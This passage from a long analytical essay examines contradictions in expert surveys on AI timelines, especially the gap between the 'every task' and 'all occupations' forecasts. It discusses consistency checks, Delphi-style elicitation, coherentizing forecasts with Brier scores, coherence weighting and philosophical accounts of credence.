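| Size | The forecast was outside set limits, such as −2% to 30% for annual growth | No |
| Shares | Unemployment and the three kinds of work added up to more than 100% | Nearly always |

The range check follows from the rules of probability. If growth has at least a 50% chance of being 5% or lower in every scenario, it has at least a 50% chance of being 5% or lower overall, so the overall median cannot be above 5%.

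The weighted-average check is much weaker than it sounds. Let q be the overall forecast and m the weighted average of the three scenario forecasts. The published rule flags a person only if

|q − m| > 5 × |q|.

Suppose someone gives rapid progress an 80% chance and the other two scenarios 10% each. She forecasts growth of 2% under slow progress, 3% under moderate and 10% under rapid, so the weighted average is 8.5%. If her overall forecast is 2.5%, the difference is 6 percentage points, far below the 12.5 needed to flag her. She also passes the range check, because 2.5% is between 2% and 10%. Yet her answers are consistent only if she sees at least a 37.5% chance of growth of 2.5% or less under rapid progress, where her median is 10%. For labor force participation, where typical forecasts were around 60%, the difference would have to exceed 300 percentage points, so the rule could never flag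 anyone.

The researchers emailed the economists, AI specialists and superforecasters who had failed a check. In the email, they explained the check, listed the answers concerned and encouraged people to correct any misunderstandings or typing errors. They also said that people did not have to change answers that reflected their real beliefs. They offered another $50 to those who reported spending substantial time on the review. The researchers did not contact the public.

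After respondents revised their answers, the researchers excluded people only for failing the range check, and only for the outcome and year concerned. They did not report how many people each check flagged or how many changed their answers. The sample sizes in their main charts show how many people they excluded for still failing the range check for at least one of the two years.

| Group | Left out for economic growth | Left out for labor force participation | Growth around 2050 under rapid progress, before and after |
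|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5 of 69 (7%) | 9 of 69 (13%) | 3.5% → 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 5 of 52 (10%) | 5 of 52 (10%) | 5.4% → 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3 of 38 (8%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 4.5% → 4.0% |
| General public | 140 of 401 (35%) | 175 of 401 (44%) | 5.0% → 4.5% |

The experts' answers about growth appear four times as consistent as the public's, but we can't tell how much of this difference comes from the emails. The experts' figures count only the contradictions that remained after the emails, while the public had no chance to revise. We don't have the experts' original failure rate.

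The researchers describe the effect on the results as small. No group's overall growth forecast moved by more than 0.2 points, and the economists' stayed at 2.5% for both years. Forecasts under rapid progress moved by up to half a point. The median can stay stable even when many people contradict themselves, since removing more than a third of the public sample left its overall forecast for 2030 at 2.4%.

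Four of the seven checks flag unusual opinions rather than contradictions. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster reports that he predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050 in a similar survey by the institute. The same answer here would have failed the size check, and he would have received an email but stayed in the sample. His case is a good reason to exclude people only for real contradictions.

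His case also shows that consistency checks can miss a misread question, since someone can misread it and still answer consistently. He expected machines to replace most human labor in the 2030s under both moderate and rapid progress, and he suspects that his reading of the scenarios was "a fairly poor match" for the intended one.

Participants needed eight hours on average, compared with about a quarter of an hour for ESPAI, and the experts were paid $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, 147 (3%) finished the survey, while ESPAI had a response rate of 15% in 2023. Bayesian Investor notes that only 30 of roughly 2,200 invited AI industry professionals took part, and doubts that they were a random sample. Careful questioning may produce more consistent answers from a less typical group of respondents.

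### What structured elicitation adds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is one of several established methods that have experts revise their estimates after feedback. Experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two.

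The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between the two rounds. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested it with 76 participants in eight groups, who forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. Feedback and discussion improved both individual and group judgments, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. Discussion might also help in a survey of AI researchers, who may disagree about what a "task" is.

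These studies measured accuracy, but a more accurate group can still contradict itself. The Delphi method shows people how others answered the same question, which makes their answers more similar but doesn't prompt them to compare their own HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Even after months of discussion, the median chance of explosive growth among superforecasters in the 2022 tournament was lower by 2100 than by 2070.

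The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) deals with coherence more directly. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's judgments, shows the expert what it implies and lets them adjust it. The group then agrees on a single curve. On an approved curve, the probability that AI has arrived by a given year cannot fall as the year gets later. But SHELF treats one quantity at a time unless the facilitator links several. Its accuracy is also hard to test, because people often use it for quantities whose true value they won't learn for years.

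### Agreement for the wrong reasons

People may also make their answers agree without changing their minds. Someone who has just given "every task" a 35% chance may write 35% for "every occupation" because she can see that the answers should match. Her answers would then be consistent because of how the survey was designed, even if her beliefs still conflicted.

Randomizing the question order can show whether people made their answers consistent by working out what they believe or by copying their first answer. If they are working it out, those who see "task" first and those who see "occupation" first should give similar pairs of answers. If they are copying, those who start with "task" will end near 35% for both questions, and those who start with "occupation" near 12%. Each person would look consistent, but the two groups would be as far apart as before. Asking one of the questions again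 by itself a few weeks later would show whether any revision had lasted.

Excluding people who contradict themselves creates a different problem, because those who remain may be better with numbers or more patient, and may have different opinions about AI. The economic survey contains some evidence of this. The public had no chance to revise their answers, so any change in their results came from excluding people. Their growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress fell from 5.0% to 4.5%, and their forecast for labor force participation rose from 57% to 57.7%, closer to its present level of about 62%. The differences are small, but on both measures the people who passed the check expected rapid AI progress to change the economy less.

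For the experts, the published comparison mixes the effect of revision with the effect of exclusion. Three sets of results would separate them:

- A: everyone's original answers
- B: everyone's answers after revision
- C: the revised answers of people who passed the check

The difference between A and B is the effect of revision, and the difference between B and C is the effect of exclusion. The institute could calculate A, B and C from its existing data. A new survey should also include a short numeracy test, to show whether the excluded people still differ from others with the same score. It should ask only a random half of the people it flags to revise their answers, since some would change them on a second look even if nobody mentioned a contradiction.

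### An experiment on HLMI and FAOL

The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways at once, so no further analysis of the old answers can fully separate the causes. A new survey could vary the differences independently. Everyone would get some version of this question, for 10, 20 and 40 years:

> How likely is it that within 20 years unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?

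The survey would randomly and independently vary three things, giving eight versions. Half the respondents would see "occupation" instead of "task", half would first answer the five questions about particular jobs, and half would be told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Every version would tell respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and none would use the names "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) or "full automation of labor" (FAOL). The long list of single tasks would come later, so it could not affect the earlier answers. Two more groups would get the original HLMI and FAOL questions, to confirm that the old gap still exists.

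The table shows the average answer for 20 years that each of three explanations would predict if it alone accounted for the whole gap in the 2023 survey (35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL).

| Explanation | "Task", no jobs first | "Task", jobs first | "Occupation", no jobs first | "Occupation", jobs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People understand "task" more narrowly than "occupation" | 35% | 35% | 12% | 12% |
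| Thinking about hard jobs makes full automation seem less likely | 35% | 12% | 35% | 12% |
| Thinking about hard jobs matters only when the question is about occupations | 35% | 35% | 35% | 12% |

If fear of disruption explains the gap, the answers will be about 35% with the clause and 12% without it, whichever word people see and whether or not they consider jobs first. If the original names caused the gap, perhaps because "full automation of labor" makes people think of adoption, all eight versions will get similar answers and only the two original questions will differ. The explanation is probably a mixture, and the design would show how many percentage points each cause contributes.

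A few pages later, everyone would answer the same question with the other word, and with the disruption clause if their first version had it. They would then see both sets of answers side by side. Anyone who gave the "occupation" version the lower probability would be asked whether machines could do every task while some occupation remained, and what work would be left. They could then revise their answers.

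This last step separates two explanations that predict the same first answers. People who mean something narrower by "task" should keep the gap and be able to say what work they don't count as a task. People who overlooked the connection between the two questions should change their answers to close the gap. Random error would put the "task" answer above the "occupation" answer about as often as below it. If the job questions alone caused the gap, each person's two answers should be close from the start, because both come after those questions or neither does.

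The 2024 wave of ESPAI was large enough for this. With 1,580 respondents in ten equal groups, and individual answers that typically differ from the average by about 30 points, comparing the eight versions could reliably detect an effect of about five points from the word, the jobs or the clause. It could also show whether the jobs matter more for one word than for the other, if the difference were at least about ten points. Both thresholds are well below the gap to be explained, which is about 22 points (34.7% minus 12.3%, before rounding).

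The revisions would also show which forecast people give up when they see the conflict. If most raise their answer for occupations, they had thought less carefully about the late FAOL date than about the HLMI date. If most lower their answer for tasks, the HLMI date that newspapers quote is earlier than the one researchers would defend.

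## Can contradictory forecasts be corrected by calculation, and does that make them more accurate?

Nobody can now find out how the 2023 respondents would have revised their answers if they had seen both the HLMI and FAOL questions. But an analyst can still remove the contradiction by changing the probabilities just enough to satisfy the rules of probability, which researchers call coherentizing.

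### The nearest coherent forecast

The usual method replaces the original answers with the coherent set of probabilities closest to them, measured by the sum of the squared changes. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) credits the idea to a 2006 paper by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi, who called it the coherent approximation principle.

Suppose exactly one of four candidates will win, and someone gives them chances of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. These add up to 120%. Subtracting five points from each gives the closest set that adds up to 100%, which is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

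If HLMI entails FAOL, the probability of HLMI cannot be higher than that of FAOL. Yet among respondents given fixed years in 2023, the average probabilities for 20 years were 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of squared changes, moves both averages 11.2 points to 23.5%. Raising FAOL to 34.7% or lowering HLMI to 12.3% would also remove the contradiction, but would double that sum.

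The same correction gives both events about a 12% chance of happening within ten years. For the longest periods, it gives about a 40% chance of HLMI within 40 years and about the same chance of FAOL within 50 years.

### A gain however events turn out

The corrected pair is certain to get a better Brier score than the original pair. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The table shows the total score for HLMI and FAOL in each of the three outcomes the entailment allows. The improvements are calculated from unrounded scores.

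| What has happened by 2043 | Original pair (34.7%, 12.3%) | Corrected pair (23.5%, 23.5%) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither HLMI nor FAOL | 0.136 | 0.110 | 0.025 |
| Both | 1.196 | 1.170 | 0.025 |
| FAOL only | 0.890 | 0.640 | 0.249 |

Write d for the gap between the original probabilities (0.224), and let F and H be 1 if FAOL and HLMI happen and 0 if they don't. The improvement is then

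d²/2 + d × (F − H).

If HLMI entails FAOL, F is never smaller than H, so the improvement is never less than d²/2, or 0.025.

A graph shows why, with the probability of HLMI on the horizontal axis and that of FAOL on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are the corners of a triangle, and the coherent forecasts are the points on or inside it. The original pair lies outside, and moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. The summed Brier score is the squared distance to the corner for the actual outcome, so the move improves the score whichever outcome occurs.

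The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti first studied the connection between coherence and accuracy, using the Brier score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that it holds for every continuous "proper" score, meaning one on which people expect to do best by reporting exactly what they believe. For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome, but no forecast outscores a coherent one in every outcome.

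Their theorem assumes that the total score is the sum of separate scores for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) proves similar results under much weaker assumptions. Philosophers use such theorems to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability.

### Why 23.5% may still be far from the truth

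The guarantee covers only how the corrected pair scores relative to the original pair. If machines can do everything by 2043, the summed score improves by about 2%, from 1.196 to 1.170, but the corrected forecast is still poor. The correction uses no information about AI, and would turn 34.7% and 12.3% into 23.5% whatever the two forecasts were about.

Knowing which of the two answers to trust would improve the score much more. If both events happen by 2043, a forecast of 34.7% for both would score 0.853, which is 0.343 better than the original pair. If neither happens, a forecast of 12.3% for both would score 0.030, which is 0.105 better. These gains are about fourteen and four times the guaranteed one, but trusting the wrong answer would give a worse score than the original pair.

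The 23.5% figure also depends on conventions. Any shared probability between about 22.7% and 26.0% is certain to score better than the original pair on the Brier score. The nearest shared probability is 21.4% under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

Starting from individual answers instead of averages gives another figure. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) describes a method for combining forecasts from experts who each answer only some of the questions, as every ESPAI respondent did. Finding the coherent pair closest to all 837 HLMI answers and roughly 390 FAOL answers gives the larger group more weight and produces a result of 27.6%. This is outside the range guaranteed to be more accurate than the original pair when both forecasts count equally.

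The result can also depend on whether an analyst averages the forecasts before or after correcting them. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, considers how to combine the forecasts of experts who contradict both each other and themselves. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI 60% and FAOL 20%, and another gives HLMI 10% and FAOL 50%. Both averages are 35%, so an analyst who averages first finds nothing to correct. An analyst who corrects each person first changes the first researcher's answers to 40% and 40%, leaves the second's alone, and gets averages of 25% for HLMI and 45% for FAOL. No ESPAI respondent received both questions, so for HLMI and FAOL an analyst can only average first.

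### Does the correction help with real judgments?

The theorem guarantees some gain, but only experiments can show how large it is in practice. In one experiment, fifty British intelligence analysts read about a region with four tribes, learned how common twelve characteristics were in each, and estimated the probability that a particular man belonged to each tribe. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes' theorem, on the simplifying assumption that the characteristics were independent within each tribe, so they could measure each analyst's error exactly.

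The analysts' four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to about 165%. Their answers were off by an average of 23 percentage points. Coherentizing the answers, which means adjusting them to remove the contradictions, reduced this error by 35%, to 15 points. Averaging all fifty sets of corrected answers reduced it further, to 9 points.

These gains are large, but when the researchers applied the correction to randomly generated probabilities, the average error also fell by 36%, from 33 points to 21. The correction reduced error about as much for random numbers as for the analysts' estimates because most of the gain came from shrinking totals that were far too high.

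The corrected answers were not very accurate either. The correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. Someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by an average of 13.5 points, slightly less than the typical analyst after correction. Someone who copied the tribes' population shares from the briefing (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) would have been off by an average of 9.5 points, almost as accurate as the average of all fifty analysts' answers.

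This kind of gain is smaller for HLMI and FAOL. The analysts' totals were too high by a known amount, so the correction had to lower them. The contradiction between 34.7% and 12.3% doesn't show which number is wrong, so the correction takes their midpoint.

Predd and colleagues also tested their 2008 method on real forecasts about sport and the economy, and report gains competitive with those of rival methods. The calculation becomes difficult for larger collections of forecasts, because the number of logical connections grows quickly. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues present an algorithm that ran orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools on several real data sets. ESPAI has few linked events, so speed isn't a problem there.

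### Giving coherent people more weight

A second method measures how much coherentizing changes each person's answers, and gives more weight to people whose answers changed little. This could improve a forecast by much more than coherentizing alone, because it uses contradictions as a sign of who knows the subject.

One common formula gives each person a weight of

e^(−βι),

where ι is the distance between the person's original and corrected answers, and β sets how severe the penalty is. A respondent who gave HLMI 34.7% and FAOL 12.3% would have a distance of 0.158. With β at 10, she would count about a fifth as much as someone with coherent answers. With β at 100, she would hardly count at all.

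*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang and colleagues, 2011) compared weighted and unweighted corrections of nearly half a million estimates that roughly 16,000 people had made about the 2008 US presidential election. The weighted correction was more accurate.

In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues asked 58 students to give probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. One set of statements was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Both the correction and the weighting improved accuracy.

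Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these answers to find out how much the weighting contributes by itself. They corrected everyone's answers, then compared a weighted average of the corrected answers with an unweighted one. They did the same with answers from 2,858 people who had worked out probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle on a fictional island. The table shows their best results next to those for the intelligence analysts.

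| Test | People | Step | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | 50 | Correcting the answers | 35% lower |
| Intelligence analysts | 50 | Weighting by coherence | Slightly higher |
| General knowledge | 58 | Weighting by coherence | Up to 21.4% lower |
| Turtle statistics | 2,858 | Weighting by coherence | Up to 38.0% lower |

The two large gains are the best results from many combinations of formula, penalty and group size. The 21.4% gain came from a formula that ranks people by coherence, with a penalty so severe that the second-ranked person counts for almost nothing. In effect, the analysts used only the answers of the most coherent person on each topic, or of several people if they tied for first.

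The measure of error may also make the weighting look better than it is. Collins and colleagues used the average absolute difference between the probability and the truth, which is not a proper score when the answer is either true or false. On that measure, someone who is 60% sure of a statement has an expected error of 0.48 if she says so, but only 0.40 if she claims to be certain. Severe weighting tended to select people who were both coherent and certain, so part of its apparent benefit would have come from the measure. The measure can't explain all of the benefit, since Karvetski and colleagues had found an improvement with the Brier score.

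### Why coherent people are sometimes right

Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons why weighting works. In the turtle task, people needed the rules of probability to reach the right answer, so anyone who applied them correctly was both coherent and accurate. In the moon example, a person who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, which is coherent even if she doesn't know the rules of probability, so coherence helps to identify the people who know the answer.

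The second effect was stronger when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. People who didn't know the answer could keep their probabilities consistent when the statements came one after another, but rarely did when other topics came in between. Spacing out related questions therefore makes contradictions more frequent and more informative.

Neither reason applies well to AI timelines. Respondents can't calculate the date of HLMI from given statistics, and nobody knows it the way people know who first walked on the moon. A researcher's forecasts may be coherent because she understands the subject, or because she noticed that two questions were connected. In the general-knowledge task, weighting people by their coherence on other topics also gave only small gains in accuracy when the statements were spaced out, and almost none when they were together.

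Some people also give coherent answers by accident. In the turtle experiments, four participants answered 50% to every question. Their answers were perfectly coherent but off by about 25 points on average, and weighting that strongly favored coherence sometimes let them dominate the result.

ESPAI has a larger group like this. An analyst could give more weight to FAOL respondents who did not rate FAOL as more probable than the automation of surgeons, which FAOL includes. But a person who gives FAOL a probability of 0% always passes this check, and at least 15% of respondents given fixed years answered 0% even for the 50-year period. Weighting would increase their influence whether or not they had thought hard about the question, and could make the FAOL date, already the later of the two, even later.

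### Consistency and accuracy across forecasters

Studies of whether more coherent people are more accurate have produced mixed results. Several early experiments found no reliable connection, although Collins and colleagues consider them too small to detect one. Later work found a connection, and in one study superforecasters did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence.

Language models are easier to study because they can answer thousands of linked questions without fatigue or memory of their earlier answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues generated sets of logically related questions about future events. They measured each model's inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its probabilities, much like the trade on HLMI and FAOL contracts described earlier. More consistent forecasters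 tended to have better Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known.

This makes consistency useful for comparing forecasters when the outcomes aren't yet known, as with AI timelines. But a stronger model is likely to be better at both logic and judging events, so the correlation doesn't imply that making a particular model more consistent would make it more accurate. A program that answered 50% to every question would pass any check on opposites or entailment, even though its answers contained no information about the future. The comparison also used questions that had already been settled, so it is weaker evidence about forecasts for the 2040s.

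### One curve for tasks and jobs

In the best-known attempt to resolve the contradiction in ESPAI, Adamczewski pools the 2023 HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast of when machines could do "all tasks or occupations". Far more people answered the HLMI question, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight. The forecast probability reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

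This is closely related to coherentizing. If he had averaged the probabilities, the merged figure for 20 years in the fixed-years group would have been exactly the 23.5% calculated above. He instead takes the median of the pooled curves, though he has "very low" confidence in that choice. The choice makes little difference to the middle of the forecast. Averaging the two curves he reproduces with the original method, using straight lines between their published points, gives a 50% date of about 2080.

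The weights matter more. If every respondent counted equally instead of every question, the same rough calculation would give about 2068. Weighting the questions equally is reasonable, since AI Impacts decided how many people received each one, but it makes the result depend on which wordings the survey included. Adding a third question that produced dates like those for HLMI would make the merged date earlier even if no researcher changed their mind.

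Adamczewski argues for merging mainly on the practical ground that readers will remember only one date. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ a lot as well, so anyone who objects to every merger would have to reject their headline dates too. This is a strong reply to a general objection to combining framings. It is weaker against an objection only to merging the "every task" and "all occupations" answers, because these may not concern the same event, while the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers certainly do.

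The merged forecast does not show how far apart the answers were. Adamczewski suggests that a one-sentence summary give 2048 to 2103 as the period in which experts most expect full automation to become possible. The original 50% dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, both lie outside that range. He also reports that the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, which he describes as substantial disagreement. Some of that spread is disagreement, but some arises because the experts answered different questions, as he acknowledges in a note.

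None of this adds new information about what researchers expect, but a LessWrong post, *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, introduces his results as a correction to the usual story. The merged date is later than the HLMI date only because it includes the FAOL answers, which Grace and colleagues had already published alongside the HLMI answers.

Averaging the two dates is a mistake if respondents meant two different events. If they understood HLMI as machines that can complete any well-defined assignment, and FAOL as machines that can take over every job, both original dates could be right. The averaged date of 2073 would then be 26 years too late for HLMI and 43 years too early for FAOL.

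If HLMI and FAOL are separate events, HLMI can happen by 2043 without FAOL, and in that case the corrected pair's Brier score is 0.199 worse than the original pair's. If the original averages are good estimates and FAOL still requires HLMI, the probability of this outcome is 34.7% minus 12.3%, or 22.4%. In all other cases the correction improves the score by 0.025, as before. Overall, the correction is expected to worsen the score by 0.025.

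So merging gains 0.025 if respondents had one event in mind, and loses 0.025 on average if they had two. By this measure, an analyst should merge the answers only if she thinks respondents probably had one event in mind. The case for merging is stronger if the two averages are poor estimates even of separate events, since moving two bad forecasts closer together can improve them by chance.

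## Can contradictory answers be read as probabilities people hold?

Merging the HLMI and FAOL answers makes sense only if the numbers represent what respondents believe. When a newspaper reports that AI researchers think there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, it assumes that the researchers had a probability in mind and that the survey recorded it.

### What an answer has to be

A person's credence in a claim is the philosophers' term for how strongly she believes it. Someone with a 30% credence in rain thinks rain is less likely than not, packs a coat if getting wet would be bad enough, and says "about 30%" when a friend asks. Treating a researcher's survey answer as her credence assumes three things. First, she had that credence before she was asked and will keep it until she learns something relevant. Second, it guides her choices, such as which bets she accepts or which research project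 she starts. Third, the question measures her credence instead of creating it.

The last assumption can fail even when the first two hold. The LEAP panelists who predicted a share of votes may well have had credences about rapid AI progress, but they "were not asked about probabilities in the first place", as a critic objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

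ESPAI asks for probabilities, but some of the percentages respondents gave look like misunderstandings. Far more people than Grace and colleagues expected answered 0% or 100% when asked how much less progress AI would have made with half the funding or half the researcher effort.

### A bet that loses whatever happens

The classic argument that credences should be coherent is about betting. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 34.7% in HLMI by 2043 and 12.3% in FAOL by then, the averages from the 2023 survey. If her credences guide her bets, she will pay or accept $34.70 for a ticket that pays $100 if HLMI arrives by 2043, and $12.30 for the same ticket on FAOL. An opponent sells her the HLMI ticket and buys the FAOL ticket from her.

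| What has happened by 2043 | HLMI ticket she bought | FAOL ticket she sold | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −$34.70 | +$12.30 | −$22.40 |
| Both | +$65.30 | −$87.70 | −$22.40 |
| FAOL only | −$34.70 | −$87.70 | −$122.40 |

If HLMI entails FAOL, these are the only possibilities, and she loses at least $22.40 in each. Nobody can guarantee a loss for a person whose prices obey the rules of probability. The theorem about Brier scores supports the same requirement of coherence without involving money. A researcher who thinks HLMI could arrive without FAOL does not face a certain loss, because she would win $77.60 if that happened.

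A researcher who would accept both bets may still have credences. She would have none if a credence were by definition a betting price that fits the rules of probability, but Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reject such definitions in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a monk who has no preferences, and so no inclination to bet, but who still finds some things more likely than others. On their view, coherence is a standard for credences that people can fail to meet. The betting argument fits this view better, since it is a criticism of the credences the researcher has.

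Bets on HLMI are also a poor measure of credence. Suppose the researcher expects a dollar to be worth half as much to her once machines can do everything. If she pays for her ticket when the bet is settled, a credence of 34.7% makes the fair price $21 rather than $34.70. An observer who treated the price as her credence would underestimate it by about 14 points.

People can also be more or less incoherent. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed measuring the degree of incoherence by comparing the certain loss with the money at stake. One of their measures divides the loss by the total the person would have to set aside to cover the worst result of each bet. The researcher above would have to set aside $34.70 and $87.70, so her degree of incoherence is $22.40 / $122.40, or 18%. The same calculation gives 9% for the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, whose median chance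 of explosive growth was 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100, and less than 1% for the superforecasters, whose medians were 3.75% and 3%.

Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that people who can't be fully coherent can still benefit from becoming more coherent. The superforecasters' figures could easily be slightly incoherent credences. An 18% degree of incoherence could also occur in credences, but it makes it more urgent to ask whether the answers come from a stable mental state at all.

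### Four readings and what they predict

There are at least four ways to understand the answers. Respondents could hold actual probabilities that the survey measures with some error. They could hold ranges of probability and report single points from them. They could draw on separate sets of beliefs for different questions. Or they could construct their answers on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

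| Reading | Same question asked again | Question reworded | Both answers shown together | A bet is offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence measured with error | Answers scatter around a fixed value | No change on average | She returns to her settled view | She accepts odds close to her answer |
| Imprecise credence | Answers wander within a range | Answers may move within the range | She names a range | She refuses prices inside the range |
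| Divided belief | Same answer each time | Large change, but only if the wording calls up other beliefs | She sees the conflict and revises | She accepts both losing bets if they come separately |
| Constructed answer | Answers vary, most among people who have thought little | Large changes, even from the answer format | She constructs a new answer, which may not last | Her price depends on how the offer is worded |

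There is good evidence on how rewording a question changes the answers. There is much less evidence on whether people give the same answer when asked again, and most of it comes from the 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Nobody has shown ESPAI respondents their HLMI and FAOL answers together or offered them bets.

### Credences measured with error

Few people can tell whether their confidence is 34% or 38%. They round, misremember or hurry, but a large sample should cancel these errors. The HLMI answers are very reproducible when the wording stays the same. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with those from the four new venues. The two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months, and their dates for 33 of the 38 milestones compared differed by less than half a year. The answers also show a repeated difference between groups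 that random numbers wouldn't produce. In all three waves up to 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly earlier than those who took it in North America.

Reproducible answers can still be inaccurate. Most people see the same optical illusion, and averaging their reports doesn't correct it. If the answers were credences plus random error, asking for years and asking for probabilities should give about the same HLMI date, but they don't. Random error also can't explain why the answers put HLMI earlier than FAOL.

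This reading works better if each wording has its own constant bias, so that the two sets of answers differ by a fixed amount. That fits the changes over time well. Grace (2022) reports that the wait for HLMI in that year's survey was 29 years among people who gave years and 46 among people who gave probabilities. In 2023 the waits were 17 and 34 years. Both had fallen by 12 years, leaving the gap at 17. The proportional falls were less similar, at 41% and 26%. Still, something that affects answers to both wordings had changed. These figures don't show which wording gives the right answer.

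### Credences without a precise value

Perhaps a researcher has no exact credence in HLMI by 2043, and shouldn't have one. James Joyce defends this view in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). He argues that when the evidence is thin or ambiguous, a single number is more precise than the evidence justifies. He represents a person's opinion by a set of probability functions. The person is more confident of one thing than another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher probability than the second.

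Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) connects such ranges to bets. A person has a highest price at which she will buy a ticket and a lowest price at which she will sell it, and between the two she does neither. Suppose a researcher's range for HLMI is 5% to 45% and her range for FAOL is 5% to 50%. She won't buy the HLMI ticket at $34.70 or sell the FAOL ticket at $12.30, so the opponent can't exploit her. But if a survey requires one number for each event, she could answer 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL, since both are inside her ranges. These answers contradict each other even though her opinion is consistent, because every committee member gives FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI.

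This is an attractive explanation for the gap between the two answer formats. The median respondent who supplied probabilities gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent who supplied years said the chance would reach 50% by then. A range from 30% to 50% seems reasonable for a question this hard.

The answers about FAOL require a much wider range. Half the people given fixed years put the chance of FAOL within 20 years at 2% or less. If HLMI entails FAOL, any committee member who gives FAOL a 2% chance must give HLMI at most 2%. Someone whose answers matched all three medians would therefore need a range for HLMI that runs at least from 2% to 50%. A person can be that uncertain, but she could hardly use such a range to decide anything.

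Imprecision also doesn't explain why people asked about occupations pick numbers near the bottom of the range while people asked about tasks pick higher ones. Something in the question must cause the difference.

### Beliefs in separate compartments

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalls that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He didn't notice the conflict because he used different beliefs on different occasions. He still had beliefs about the street.

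Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo extend the idea to credences, or degrees of belief, in *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022). They represent a person's state of mind as a set of credence functions, each guiding her in a particular kind of situation. Each function is coherent with respect to the obvious logical connections, and further connections become available to her as her attention shifts.

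An AI researcher's beliefs could easily be divided in this way. When asked about "every task", she might think of benchmarks, which AI systems have beaten one after another, but when asked about "all occupations", she might think of her colleagues and her dentist, much of whose work no benchmark covers. Each set of beliefs supports a definite answer, and she has never had a reason to compare them. This would explain why the switch from tasks to occupations had a huge effect while an extra example of safety research had none. It also fits the low rate of falling probabilities, because respondents give those three numbers while thinking about the same things.

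The effect of the answer format is a problem for the theory that researchers hold separate sets of beliefs. Asking for a probability instead of a year doubled the predicted wait for HLMI, even though the event, the definition and the examples stayed the same. If the theory explains this by giving researchers one set of beliefs for years and another for percentages, it can explain any effect of wording by adding another set, so no such effect could count against it.

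### Answers constructed on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse reached a bleaker conclusion about voters in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using a study that interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. On some issues, many switched sides between interviews. If their opinions had been changing gradually, answers two years apart would have agreed more than answers four years apart, but the agreement was about the same. Converse inferred that a minority had firm opinions on these issues and that the rest answered almost as if tossing a coin.

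John Zaller and Stanley Feldman gave a kinder explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). Most people have many considerations relevant to an issue, and these often conflict. When an interviewer asks a question, people average the considerations that happen to come to mind, which depend partly on the question itself. They form an answer on the spot from things they really think.

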